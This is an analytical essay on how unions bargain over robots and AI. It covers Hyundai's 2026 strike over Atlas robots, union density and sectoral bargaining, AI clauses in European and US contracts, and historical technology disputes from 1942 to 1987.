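In 2026 a powerful union in South Korea struck over pay, job security and robots that its employer had not yet installed. Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In January the group announced that it would start using Atlas at its electric vehicle plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028, and Boston Dynamics (2026) gave 2030 as the target for expanding to other countries.

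Hyundai's Korean union answered on January 22 that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. The union was demanding a veto, the highest step on the six-step scale.

According to The Asia Business Daily (2026), the union argued that three workers earning 100 million won each (about $70,000) cost 300 million won a year, while a robot costs only maintenance after purchase. Analysts put the price of an Atlas robot at about 200 million won, and The Korea Times put its upkeep at up to 14 million won a year. On those figures, a robot would pay for itself in about eight months if it worked around the clock and replaced all three workers, or in a little over two years if it replaced only one. Both estimates leave out the cost of breakdowns and of the engineers who would look after the robots. Management said robots would take over dangerous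 and repetitive tasks and create new kinds of work.

In June more than 86 percent of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, and the union gained the legal right to do so when a state committee suspended mediation. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reported that the union wanted "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". It also wanted 30 percent of the previous year's net profit as a bonus, more than 3 trillion won in total.

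The strikes began in July with part-day stoppages and a refusal to work extra shifts. On August 21 the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By the end, each member had struck for 60 hours, which stopped the two-shift production lines for 120 hours.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Industry sources quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* put it at around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts it at more than 1 trillion won. The higher estimate works out at about 42 million won per vehicle, a plausible average price. For the same number of vehicles, the lower one would mean about 18 million won each, too little for most Hyundai models, so it is probably a loose minimum or counts fewer vehicles. Lost profit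 would be much smaller than either figure, and Hyundai hoped to make up some of the production later in the year.

Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on August 25. Members ratified it on August 31 with 61.55 percent of 31,166 votes, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). The union has 39,638 members; the figure of 400,000 in The Korea Times is a misprint. Workers got a raise of 100,000 won a month, about 4 percent, plus bonuses and shares. The union valued the package at around 40 million won per member, or about 1.6 trillion won in total. Hyundai also agreed to withdraw ten claims for damages and seizure of assets against the union.

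The union got much less on robots. Hyundai promised to share information about new businesses and technologies and to respond to industry changes jointly with the union. The two sides will also discuss employment when new businesses launch, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters report based on the agreement. No account of the deal mentions a veto. These terms belong near the bottom of the six-step scale, with notice and consultation. The first robots are still due in Georgia in 2028.

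The union had bargained over production technology before. Its 2023 deal covered introducing a new casting process, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*. But agreeing on one technology does not by itself give a union the right to approve the next.

Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) present the deal as a trade of automation for jobs. That seems generous, because by their own figures more than 2,000 production workers retire each year, so the agreed hires would replace at most one in eight of those retiring over two years. Hyundai can still shrink its workforce substantially without layoffs if it hires no more than it promised.

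The strikes probably won the union little of what it got on technology. On July 6, before most of the 60 hours of strikes, the two sides were already close to an agreement to consult on AI, batteries and the running of electric vehicle plants (이데일리, *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다*, 2026). Two days later they agreed to commission research on replacing hourly pay with a monthly salary, which would protect workers' incomes if robots reduced their hours (황, *현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토*, 2026). The union at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, reached a tentative deal on the same day as Hyundai's without striking. It also got a promise of a joint response to industrial change, with efforts to protect jobs (홍, *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, 2026). But the strikes at Hyundai may have influenced Kia's management, so Kia's deal is weaker evidence of what Hyundai's union could have won without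 them.

It is unclear how hard the Hyundai union pushed on robots. Lee called new technology one of the main obstacles to a deal, whereas 헤럴드경제 미주판 listed pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers. The union may have used the robot demand partly to get more money. Many members will have retired before robots reach the Korean plants in large numbers, so they had good reason to prefer the bonus.

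### Moving the work elsewhere

The union's other difficulty was that it could shut down Hyundai's plants in Korea but not the one in Georgia. In its January statement, the union attacked both robots and the transfer of production overseas. It blamed the Georgia plant for a shortage of work at two Korean plants, according to *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”* (김, 2026). The union also said that the Georgia plant could make fewer than 100,000 vehicles a year, but that it could make more than 500,000 by 2028. If so, the plant could have replaced little of the production Hyundai lost in the summer of 2026, but it could replace a lot in a strike a few years later.

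An employer that can move production has a better alternative to a deal with its workers, even if it never moves. How much better depends on when the two sides bargain. Suppose a carmaker needs a $350 million production line, at home or abroad, to build a new model for seven years, and its other costs are $10 million a year lower at home. Before the company chooses a site, the union at home can win terms that cost up to $10 million a year, because beyond that the company would do better abroad. Once the line is in place at home, moving would mean buying another one, which would cost $50 million a year over the seven years (ignoring interest and the old line's resale value). The union can then win terms that cost up to $60 million a year.

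The company will therefore want a long contract signed before it invests, and the union will want to know where the next model will be built. In the summer of 2026, Korean carmakers' unions asked for future work more than for pay, according to *완성차 하투, 임금보다 '미래 일감' 요구…AI·로봇이 바꾼 노사협상* (이, 2026). A commitment to build a particular model at a particular plant protects workers against production moving elsewhere, but the company could still build the model there with robots.

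An employer might also move production for reasons unrelated to the union's strength. Hyundai faces a 15 percent US tariff on cars it ships from Korea, so it would have reason to build in Georgia even if its Korean workers never went on strike. But the extra capacity strengthens its position against the union, whatever its motive for building there.

Many workers have jobs that cannot be moved abroad. A bank can move its call center to Manila, but a Las Vegas hotel needs its rooms cleaned on site. Some technology makes work easier to move without automating it. A crane operator who works by video does not have to be at the port, or even in the same country. That gives dockworkers a reason to oppose remote control even where each crane keeps its own operator.

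## Union density, coverage and who sits at the table

Even a hotel cleaner, whose job cannot move abroad, will not win a limit on AI by asking alone, because the hotel can refuse and lose at most one cleaner. Bargaining power depends heavily on how many workers would stop work together. The usual measure of this is union density, the share of workers in a group who are union members.

### What density adds

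Each striker does more damage when more people join the strike. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims adjusters, and its managers and temporary staff can do the work of 20. If 30 adjusters walk out, the insurer processes 10 percent fewer claims. If 90 walk out, it processes 70 percent fewer, so three times as many strikers cause seven times the loss.

Members also bring in money. A lawyer or a software specialist costs a union of 200 people about as much as a union of 20,000. If each member pays $600 a year in dues, the smaller union has $120,000 a year for everything it does. In the United States, a union must represent everyone in its bargaining unit, and about half the states let workers who benefit from its contract pay the union nothing.

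Part of the money goes on expertise, which many unions lack. In a 2023 survey of European service unions, many did not understand how AI worked, let alone how to negotiate over it, according to *Shaping the Future of Work* by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects data on pay and contracts. A small union can borrow some of this knowledge by copying clauses from WageIndicator's database, which holds more than 3,000 collective agreements from 75 countries, according to the foundation's *Identifying Collective Bargaining Practices on AI in the European services sectors*.

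A union can have high density and little bargaining power. If every worker at a call center joins a union a month before the company replaces the center with software, density is 100 percent but the union has almost no leverage. The 250 port guards in California had far more bargaining power than most unions many times their size.

### Who has a union and who is exposed to AI

Unions represented 16.5 million US employees, or 11.2 percent, in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The share varies widely by type of work.

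| Group | Employees, 2025 | Share with union representation |
|---|---|---|
| Education, training and library jobs | 9.4 million | 35.9% |
| Protective service jobs, such as police and firefighters | 3.3 million | 34.1% |
| Construction and extraction jobs | 6.9 million | 17.4% |
| Transportation and material moving jobs | 11.1 million | 14.1% |
| Office and administrative support jobs | 15.8 million | 9.9% |
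| Computer and mathematical jobs | 6.5 million | 4.4% |
| Sales jobs | 12.2 million | 3.1% |
| Finance industry, excluding insurance | 4.7 million | 1.1% |

The two groups at the top consist largely of public employees, whose overall rate is 36.4 percent, against 6.8 percent in the private sector. These two groups also have the weakest right to strike. Such broad groups can hide occupations where unions are strong, such as dockworkers, who are counted with delivery drivers and warehouse staff. The figures exclude the self-employed. The average also omits October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so small changes from the year before mean little.

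Many of the workers whom AI could affect most are near the bottom of the table. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) ranks occupations by "observed exposure", which combines what a language model could do in theory with what people use Anthropic's model Claude for at work. The measure gives more weight to automating a task than to helping a person with it. Computer programmers rank highest, with 75 percent of their work covered, followed by customer service workers. Claude covered 33 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs as a whole, although a language model could in theory do 94 percent. The usage data come from 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

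In 2024, Brookings' *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* described a "stark mismatch" between the jobs most exposed to generative AI and the places where unions are strong. One reason is that the most exposed workers tend to be better educated and better paid, as Anthropic found. A programmer with three job offers can bargain alone and may see little point in paying dues. But AI could weaken that leverage by making offers scarcer for every programmer at once, and by then it may be too late to build a union that can win much.

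The mismatch applies mainly to language models. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines Anthropic's measure with four others to sort 831 occupations from "low" to "very high" exposure. Most of these measures leave out image and video generation, and none covers industrial robots, so car workers and dockworkers may look safer in such rankings than they are. The bureau warns that high exposure is not a forecast of job losses.

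### Density and coverage

Union density is the share of workers who are union members, while coverage is the share whose terms are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they have joined the union. The two are close in the United States because unions mostly win contracts one employer or workplace at a time, usually where they already have majority support. There are 14.7 million union members in the country, and only 1.8 million other workers are covered by union contracts.

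In France, only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover more than nine in ten. Unions negotiate with employers' associations for a whole sector, such as banking or metalworking. An agreement binds the firms in the association, which must apply it to all their staff. The government can then extend it to every other firm in the sector, and routinely does. Coverage is similarly high in Austria because nearly every private firm must belong to the chamber that negotiates for employers.

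A bank clerk in Paris can therefore have a right to training on AI tools without ever meeting a union representative. But that right depends partly on the government's willingness to extend agreements, and a future government could stop extending them.

### Workplace, firm or sector

People who bargain at a single workplace know the work and the software well, so they can write detailed clauses. But the employer may be able to avoid those clauses by moving the work to another site. A contract for the whole firm prevents this, though the firm must still compete with rivals that have accepted no limits.

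A sectoral agreement also binds a firm's rivals. The elasticity formula from the previous section gives a sense of how much this can matter. A hard-to-replace group with half of all costs had an elasticity of 0.65, assuming that a 1 percent price rise reduced sales by 1.2 percent. That assumption might fit an industry whose firms all raise prices together. If one firm raises its price by 1 percent alone, customers can go elsewhere, and it might lose 5 percent of its sales. The elasticity is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.55. A limit on AI that made the group's work 2 percent more expensive would eliminate about 5 percent of its jobs if it applied to one firm, and 1.3 percent if it applied to every firm in the industry.

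Firms covered by the same agreement can accept a limit on AI more easily because they can all pass the cost on to customers. This advantage shrinks if foreign companies can sell into the market, or if a start-up built around AI falls outside the agreement.

Advocates in the United States argue for bargaining across whole sectors. *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that union density alone is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes. Sectoral bargaining would also reach people who have little prospect of organizing their own workplace, such as the staff of a small accounting firm. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* proposes that a sectoral agreement set a floor and leave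 each workplace free to negotiate something better.

There are serious objections to extending agreements to employers that didn't negotiate them. A staffing rule that suits a bank with 50,000 employees could be unworkable for a broker with 12, and large firms might welcome a rule that burdens smaller competitors. Extension also binds workers who had no part in the negotiations. Wider coverage may also reduce union density, because workers can get the terms without joining. The union would then have less money and a weaker strike threat the next time it negotiates.

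US employers can already choose to bargain jointly, as port employers do with the International Longshoremen's Association, but few industries do. Employers elsewhere are often reluctant too. In Luxembourg, unions proposed a national agreement on AI, but the union OGBL believes employers want to bargain company by company instead, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025).

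### What European agreements include

Wide coverage does not guarantee strong limits. Belgium's 2024 talks in banking and insurance concentrated on training, and their AI clauses referred to a 1983 national agreement. That agreement requires an employer planning a major investment in technology to explain it in writing and consult employee representatives about the social consequences. These duties amount only to notice and consultation, the bottom two steps of the six-step scale.

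Ireland's public service agreement for 2024 to 2026 gives the employer more than it gives the unions. It commits the unions to "cooperation with change", including the use of AI to deliver services. A count that treats every agreement mentioning AI as a bargaining success would wrongly include this one.

A 2024 company agreement in Denmark, between the union 3F and the cleaning platform Hilfr, goes much further. It makes all of Hilfr's cleaners employees rather than contractors. Hilfr must explain and justify its algorithms' decisions, and workers can contest them through Denmark's system for labor disputes. The platform also links to an online "clubhouse" where cleaners can elect representatives and talk without the employer watching. But a company willing to sign this is probably unusual, so the contrast with Belgium does not prove that company bargaining works better. Eurofound found that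 some Spanish agreements, at both sector and company level, combine rules on algorithms with job guarantees.

Most European service unions surveyed in 2023 had no AI agreement. Kahancová (2024), in *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management*, reports that 20 percent of 90 respondents had one at company or sector level, 69 percent did not, and 11 percent did not know. The survey also found that 42 percent of unions were discussing AI with employers, though not always in formal bargaining. Eurofound repeated the 20 and 42 percent figures in September 2025, two years after the survey. The respondents came from a wider survey of 148 union representatives in 32 countries that the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, commissioned. The percentages count unions, not workers, so an agreement for a whole banking sector counts the same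 as one for a single shop.

The researchers also read about 30 agreements with relevant clauses. Roughly three quarters covered training and 62 percent covered union involvement when new technology is introduced, but only about a tenth covered monitoring. The use of chatbots in place of people was among the subjects the unions were least interested in bargaining over. ChatGPT was at most about a year old at the time, and the unions might well answer differently now.

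### What US union members report

In an Equitable Growth survey designed by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, 38 percent of US union members said their contract had a provision on monitoring or automated management, and 42 percent did not know whether it did. Members could select any of six duties their contract placed on the employer: notify workers about such tools, explain how it would use the data, limit what it collected, and let workers see the data, correct it or dispute decisions based on it.

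None of the six duties concerns replacement by AI, so a contract that banned all AI layoffs but never mentioned monitoring would count as having no provision, while one that required notice about tracking software would count as having one.

Hertel-Fernandez compared nine industries using his 2024 survey of all workers and found that the clauses were, if anything, less common where the tools were more common. Retail workers, for example, reported more monitoring than average, but union members in retail were among the least likely to report a clause. High union density did not seem to help much either. In the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, 18 percent reported a clause, compared with 55 percent in the Service Employees International Union, which represents cleaners and care workers, among others. Each figure is based on fewer than 200 people.

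Members who said their union had prepared to strike during its last negotiations were about 7 percentage points more likely to report having a clause. The difference remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for industry, union and personal characteristics. It was about the same size for unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions.

This fits the idea that a strike threat wins limits, but it is a correlation in what members reported. Unions that prepare for a strike talk to their members a lot, so those members may simply know their contracts better. The main analysis made this problem worse by counting "don't know" as having no clause, although leaving those people out gave similar results. Among members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported a clause, compared with 36 percent for contracts from 2024 or 2025. Unions are unlikely to have lost interest in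 monitoring as it spread, so some of these answers may be wrong.

Union representation also does not guarantee that every member feels they have a say. When members were asked whether they had meaningful input into technology at their job, 38 percent agreed and 34 percent disagreed. Those who reported a clause were more likely to agree.

### How automation reduces density

Automation can lower union density even if the share of workers who are members stays the same in every industry. Suppose a region has 20,000 car plant workers, half of them union members, and 80,000 service workers, a tenth of them members. Density is 18 percent. If robots replace 2,000 of the car workers and those workers move to service jobs, density falls to 17.2 percent.

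Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, found this pattern in 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish no regional figures for union membership, so the researchers estimated them. They used surveys to estimate how likely each type of worker was to be a member, and censuses to count the workers of each type in each region. They also measured how far each region had historically specialized in industries that later adopted robots. Because strong unions might prompt firms to automate, the researchers isolated the part of robot adoption that worldwide advances in computing could explain.

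An extra 17 robots per 100,000 workers lowered a region's union density by about 0.18 percentage points, roughly half of what the countries studied lost in an average year. That is 34.4 percent of a standard deviation, but the standard deviation is only about half a percentage point because it excludes national trends and lasting differences between regions.

Agnolin and colleagues found no clear effect within industries, but their estimate is imprecise and consistent with a change of about one percentage point in either direction. They attribute the regional decline to jobs moving out of manufacturing and into less unionized work, such as retail, hospitality and personal care. IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat* explains that these industries are harder to organize because workplaces are small and staff turnover is high.

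US data suggest a smaller effect and a different cause. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) compared congressional districts between 2004 and 2014 and estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the unionized share by 0.07 percentage points. US density has fallen by about 0.24 points a year since 1983, so this is less than four months of the average decline. In Balcázar's account, robots make skilled workers more productive, so they have less reason to join a union that narrows pay differences. The estimated effects were larger in districts with more educated workers. Robots also reduce what employers lose during strikes, which reduces what a union can offer any worker.

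Other researchers doubt that technology always weakens unions. Becher and Stegmueller argue in *Machines Against Workers?* that the effect of robots varies. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani found in *When Technology Manages* that European workers exposed to machine learning and remote monitoring were more likely to be union members, while those exposed to food-ordering platforms were less likely. Monitoring may give workers a reason to join, but it may also be more common in workplaces that already had a union.

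AI could even move workers into more unionized jobs. Robots removed jobs from car plants, where unions were strong, but language models may remove them from banks and software companies, where unions barely exist. If a bank analyst loses her job and retrains as a nurse, she moves from an industry where 1.1 percent of employees have union representation to an occupational group where 13.5 percent do. Such moves might raise national density slightly, but her former colleagues at the bank would still have no union.

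## What earlier strikes over new technology won

Unions fought over new machines long before AI, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the jobs. The outcomes of five disputes between 1942 and 1987 ranged from a fund for musicians to the dismissal of a whole workforce. These disputes allow a rough test of three common claims: that unions win payments and job guarantees more often than lasting bans, that they have the most leverage before employers can use the new method without their members, and that their settlements protect current members while the occupation shrinks. The disputes support the first two claims fairly well. The third fits printers and dockworkers but not Hollywood.

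### Musicians against records

By 1942 bars could replace their bands with jukeboxes, and radio stations their orchestras with records. The musicians who made those records were putting other members of their union out of work. On August 1 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, stopped all members from recording for commercial companies. They could still play in concerts and live on the radio, where most of them earned their living, so the union could keep the ban going for a long time.

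The record companies had stockpiled recordings before the ban. They also reissued old ones and recorded singers with vocal groups instead of bands. Decca, which depended on new popular songs, gave in after 13 months. RCA Victor and Columbia had large classical catalogs to sell and held out until November 1944. By then, Petrillo had refused President Franklin Roosevelt's request to end the ban.

The record companies agreed to pay the union a royalty of a quarter of a cent to five cents on each record, depending on its price. The union spent the money on free public concerts, which gave paid work to musicians who didn't make records. In 1947 Congress banned employers from paying into funds controlled solely by a union. Petrillo called another recording strike that lasted most of 1948 and won a similar fund run by an independent trustee.

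The fund provided occasional work but did not bring back the radio orchestras, which stations gave up as they switched to records. It also divided the union, because musicians who recorded for a living saw the payments go to other people. In 1958, a group of them in Los Angeles set up a rival union.

### Writers and actors against free reruns

In the late 1950s the Hollywood studios owned hundreds of films that television networks wanted to buy. Writers and actors wanted residuals, which are payments each time a company reuses their work. The writers struck from January to June 1960, and the actors, led by Ronald Reagan, from early March to mid-April. (The two groups did not strike together again until 2023.)

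For films made from 1960 onward, the actors won 6 percent of what a studio received from television, after distribution costs. The writers won 1.2 percent of the license fee. The actors gave up their claim to residuals on older films in exchange for $2.25 million toward a pension and health plan. An actor who had made 20 films in the 1950s got nothing when those films appeared on television, and some stars complained for decades. NBC began showing recent films in prime time in September 1961.

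Nobody in this dispute opposed showing films on television. Television gave the studios a second market for work that people had already done, and it also created jobs for writers and actors on its own programs. Because these occupations did not shrink, the guilds did not need job guarantees.

Later strikes in Hollywood produced similar deals. In 1980 the actors demanded 12 percent of gross revenue from home media and got 4.5 percent. In November 2007 about 12,000 writers began a 99-day strike over DVDs and the internet. They dropped their demand for higher DVD payments but won residuals for programs streamed or sold online, and union coverage for much of the professional work made for the internet. Streaming was still a small business, so the studios gave up little at the time, and neither side knew how much streaming residuals would be worth. The writers struck again over streaming pay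 in 2023.

### Dockworkers on the West Coast

The West Coast dockworkers made their deal without a strike. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, controlled hiring and enforced rules that made employers use larger gangs than they needed and sometimes handle the same cargo twice. Its president, Harry Bridges, concluded that the employers would eventually mechanize and that the union should sell these rules while they were still worth something.

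Under the agreement of October 1960, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years. The money funded early retirement, payments to long-serving men and a guarantee of weekly earnings if machines reduced the work. The employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered dockworker. The promise did not cover men without full registration, who got work only when there was enough for everyone else. In return, the employers could cut gang sizes and bring in new equipment.

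Cargo grew so fast that the employers never had to pay out on the earnings guarantee, and they saved far more than $29 million. But then containers spread and the workforce shrank. In 1971 the dockworkers struck for 130 days and won a stronger guarantee of weekly pay.

The East Coast union made a similar deal in 1964, after a strike, as Freeman describes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2021). It accepted smaller work gangs, and the employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to men who regularly reported for work. More than 35,000 men were registered in the port of New York in 1954 and 21,600 in 1970. By 1989, about 8,000 men were moving 50 percent more cargo than the 35,000 had.

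### New York's newspaper printers

New York's printers came closest to a lasting veto over technology. They worked on Linotypes, keyboard machines that cast each line of text in molten lead, and their union, Typographical Union No. 6, decided who could touch the type. Its members had the right to reset advertisements that outside shops had already set, which cost the publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012). By the early 1960s the publishers wanted to run the machines from punched tape and then stop using lead.

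The union struck four newspapers on December 8, 1962, and the owners of the others locked out their staff. The strike lasted 114 days, and both sides had prepared for a long one. All but one of the papers had strike insurance, and printers across the country voted almost three to one to give 3 percent of their earnings to the strike fund. The publishers split first, when the *New York Post* left their association and resumed printing in March.

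The printers won a raise of $12.63 a week, only $3.43 more than the publishers had offered before the strike. They did better on technology. According to Freeman, the papers could use the tape only within strict limits, could not lay anyone off because of it, and had to share the savings. By 1965, Time reported, the union had won a veto over automation machinery, which the mediator Theodore Kheel called "a confession of failure" by the publishers. When the *Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half the wage savings and the paper got rid of the machine, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

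The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, struck *The New York Times* in 1965 for the same veto. The strike lasted 25 days and other papers stopped publishing too, but the Guild won only a promise that it would keep any of its jobs that involved new machines.

Four of the seven dailies had closed by 1967, and according to Vanity Fair the 1962–63 strike was partly responsible. Several were weak before the strike, and television was already taking their advertising, so it is hard to know how many would have survived without it. A ban on layoffs did not protect the printers at the papers that closed.

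The veto lasted about nine years. Freeman writes that printers at the *Daily News* began a slowdown in the spring of 1974 and that management locked them out for 18 days. Vanity Fair calls the stoppage a strike. The paper printed about two million copies a day without them. Helen Zalph, a *Daily News* printer, recalled in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* that members of other unions crossed the picket lines and did some of the printers' work.

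In July the union signed an 11-year contract with the *News* and the *Times* that let them automate whatever they liked. In exchange, 1,785 printers got jobs for life, along with a six-month paid leave and a $2,500 bonus for anyone who agreed to retire. Members approved the contract 1,009 to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*.

The *Times* set its last page in lead in July 1978. It employed 810 of the printers with guarantees, which leaves about 975 at the *Daily News*. The *Daily News* had half as many printers by 1981, Zalph said, and 167 by 1992, when it was bankrupt. Its prospective buyer wanted to cut them to 80 at once and to 15 within a few years. McKenna (1992), in *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc*, ruled that the union had good cause to refuse, but the Second Circuit overruled him in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) and let the paper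 drop the contract. The judges wrote that they had no convincing answer, "except perhaps that nothing is forever today", when the printers asked what a lifetime guarantee meant if a court would not honor it.

The *Times* stayed in business and kept its promise. Rudolph Stocker, its last printer with the guarantee, had learned to lay out advertisements on a Mac. He left in May 2016, almost 42 years after the deal (Dunlap, 2016, *The Last Hot-Type Printer Puts Down His Tools*).

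### The defeat at Wapping

London's print unions had long prevented journalists from typing their stories straight into the typesetting system. In 1978 the management of *The Times* suspended publication to force through new technology. Management gave up after almost a year, and the printers kept control of the keyboards.

Rupert Murdoch, who bought the paper in 1981, avoided that mistake. His company, News International, equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London, supposedly for a new evening paper, and staffed it with the help of the electricians' union. When about 5,500 print workers went on strike on January 24, 1986, the company dismissed them and moved its four newspapers to Wapping. Its lawyers had advised that the cheapest way to get rid of workers was to dismiss them during a strike, because strikers lost their right to redundancy pay. A trucking firm delivered the papers, so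 railway workers could not hold them up.

The unions picketed for 54 weeks. Laws passed since 1980 had made most solidarity action unlawful, and when the largest print union asked other workers not to handle the papers, a court seized the union's assets. In February 1987 the unions gave up in return for about £60 million in compensation. The strikers did not get their jobs back, and Britain's other national newspapers soon adopted the same technology.

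### Bans, payments and guarantees

| Dispute | Money | Jobs | Control over the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians, 1942–44 | Royalties for a concert fund | No guarantee | None |
| Writers and actors, 1960 | Residuals on new films, a lump sum for old ones | No guarantee | None, and none wanted |
| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | $29 million | No layoffs of fully registered men | Sold |
| New York printers, 1962–74 | Raises, a share of savings, retirement bonuses | 1,785 jobs for life | A veto until 1974, then sold |
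| London printers, 1986–87 | About £60 million after losing | None | Lost |

All the unions in the table won some money, but none kept a ban permanently. This supports the first claim, although three of the unions never sought a permanent ban. The writers and actors wanted their films shown on television, and Petrillo stopped his members from recording to win payment for records. Only the printers and dockworkers show what happens when a union tries to hold a technology back.

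In those cases the bans led to the payments, because employers later paid the dockworkers to give up their rules and the New York printers to give up their veto. A temporary ban can therefore be worth a lot to a union that gives it up for payment in time. The London printers also had a ban, but they still held it when Murdoch found a way around it.

### Before and after the machine works

In the late 1940s, when *The New York Times* feared a strike, it produced a trial edition without printers, using typewriter-like machines, according to Time's *Manhattan Project*. This took 350 typists and other extra staff, cost an estimated $20,000 a week and yielded a few hundred copies. In 1962 New York's papers still could not publish without the printers. By 1974 the *Daily News* could, and by 1986 Murdoch could publish four papers without any of the old workforce.

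This fits the second claim, but more than the technology had changed. Ten newspaper unions stood together in New York in 1962, but in 1974 some of their members did the printers' work. At Wapping, the electricians' union sided with the company, which could also use new laws against the strikers. Better machines would have weakened the printers anyway, but perhaps not as much.

The New York contract of 1974 fits the claim less well, because the printers won jobs for life only weeks after the *Daily News* had shown it could manage without them. Zalph called it "kind of a miracle". A more likely explanation is that the guarantee cost the publishers little compared with what they gained. If 5 percent of the printers left each year, the cost of keeping the rest would halve in about 14 years, while the savings from automation would last. The publishers could also automate at once, without years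 of disputes over each machine. And the *Times* had not yet had to get through a strike with the new equipment.

Bargaining early is also risky because nobody yet knows what the technology will be worth. The dockworkers sold their work rules before containers had spread, and the screenwriters agreed on internet pay when streaming had hardly begun. Both had leverage but probably settled for too little. A union can protect itself by asking for a percentage or a short contract instead of a fixed sum.

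### Who kept their jobs

The printers and dockworkers fit the third claim closely. Freeman calls the security they won for one generation "a magnificent accomplishment" but finds that New York's unions generally could not save blue-collar jobs for the next. Printers at *The Washington Post* also signed a lifetime job guarantee in 1974. About a fifth of them took a buyout immediately, and the paper offered more buyouts every two or three years, according to the postal workers' union APWU (2003).

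Some employers choose to cut jobs through attrition, by not replacing people who leave, even without a union. The *Los Angeles Times* had no printers' union, but its policy was that no permanent employee would lose a job to automation (Fleischman 1977, *The L.A. Times*). It almost stopped hiring full-time staff for its composing room in the early 1960s and switched to photographic typesetting in 1974. The remaining linotypists had at least 22 years' service.

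Compared with those men, the New York printers got a promise they could enforce in court, a bonus for retiring, and about four more years before *The New York Times* stopped using lead type. The union made a bigger difference to people without permanent posts. Its guarantee covered full-time substitutes, whereas the *Los Angeles Times* let go part-time linotypists who had worked there for as long as eight years. The comparison may understate what unions achieved, because a company that wants to keep a union out has good reason to match what unions win elsewhere.

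The entertainment settlements differed in whom they helped. In 1960 the actors gave up residuals on films they had already made and won them on future films, which favored people who had not yet started their careers. Petrillo's fund helped musicians who had never made a record. The technology probably explains the difference. A record or film keeps earning money after the work is finished, so a union can claim a share for whoever needs it or enters the field later. A typesetting computer only saves the employer wages, and the workers who would lose those wages vote on the contract.

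### The disputes that history leaves out

Historians remember these five disputes because they were long, expensive or set a pattern, so they are not a random sample. Few people outside Utica, New York, remember its 1967 newspaper strike, the subject of *Stop the Presses, Start Fighting!* (Cheney 2024). Threats that worked without a strike are even easier to miss, and so are groups too weak to threaten anything. Unions look weaker than they were when the successful threats are left out, and stronger when the weak groups are. The famous cases cannot show how often workers win, because nobody can tell from them which error is larger.

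According to Freeman's history of New York, the city's transit agency planned in December 1961 to test a subway train without a crew. The transport workers' union threatened an immediate strike, and an arbitrator had the test postponed. The union then won a two-year ban on layoffs and a driver on board during the trial. The drivers on that line kept their jobs at least partly because the agency later abandoned the train, which saved less money than expected. The union had also tacitly accepted the loss of nearly 8,000 transit jobs through attrition between 1955 and 1960, which caused far less conflict than the train did.

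At the end of the Second World War, New York's elevator operators could bring the city to a halt by walking out. Passengers then learned to press the buttons themselves, and the number of operators fell from over 24,000 in 1950 to about 11,000 in 1970. Their union could not prevent these losses, but it won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of those who lost their jobs.

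## Hollywood writers, actors and directors from 2023 to 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors struck together in 2023 for the first time since 1960, seeking limits on AI as well as more money. They and the directors, who settled without striking, won some of the most detailed AI terms in any US union contract. All three groups renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike, and the actors gained a good deal more on AI than the writers did.

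### Why the studios needed a deal

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, SAG-AFTRA represents actors, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors, assistant directors and production managers. The three guilds cover nearly all the scripted film and television that the big studios make in the United States, so a studio facing a strike can find few experienced people to hire instead. Actors are especially hard to replace once filming has begun, because a studio that has shot half a film with one lead cannot finish it with another.

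The studios bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), so a limit on AI binds a studio's main competitors too, as in a sectoral agreement. Bargaining together also helps the studios, because they can jointly refuse a demand and give every guild the same answer.

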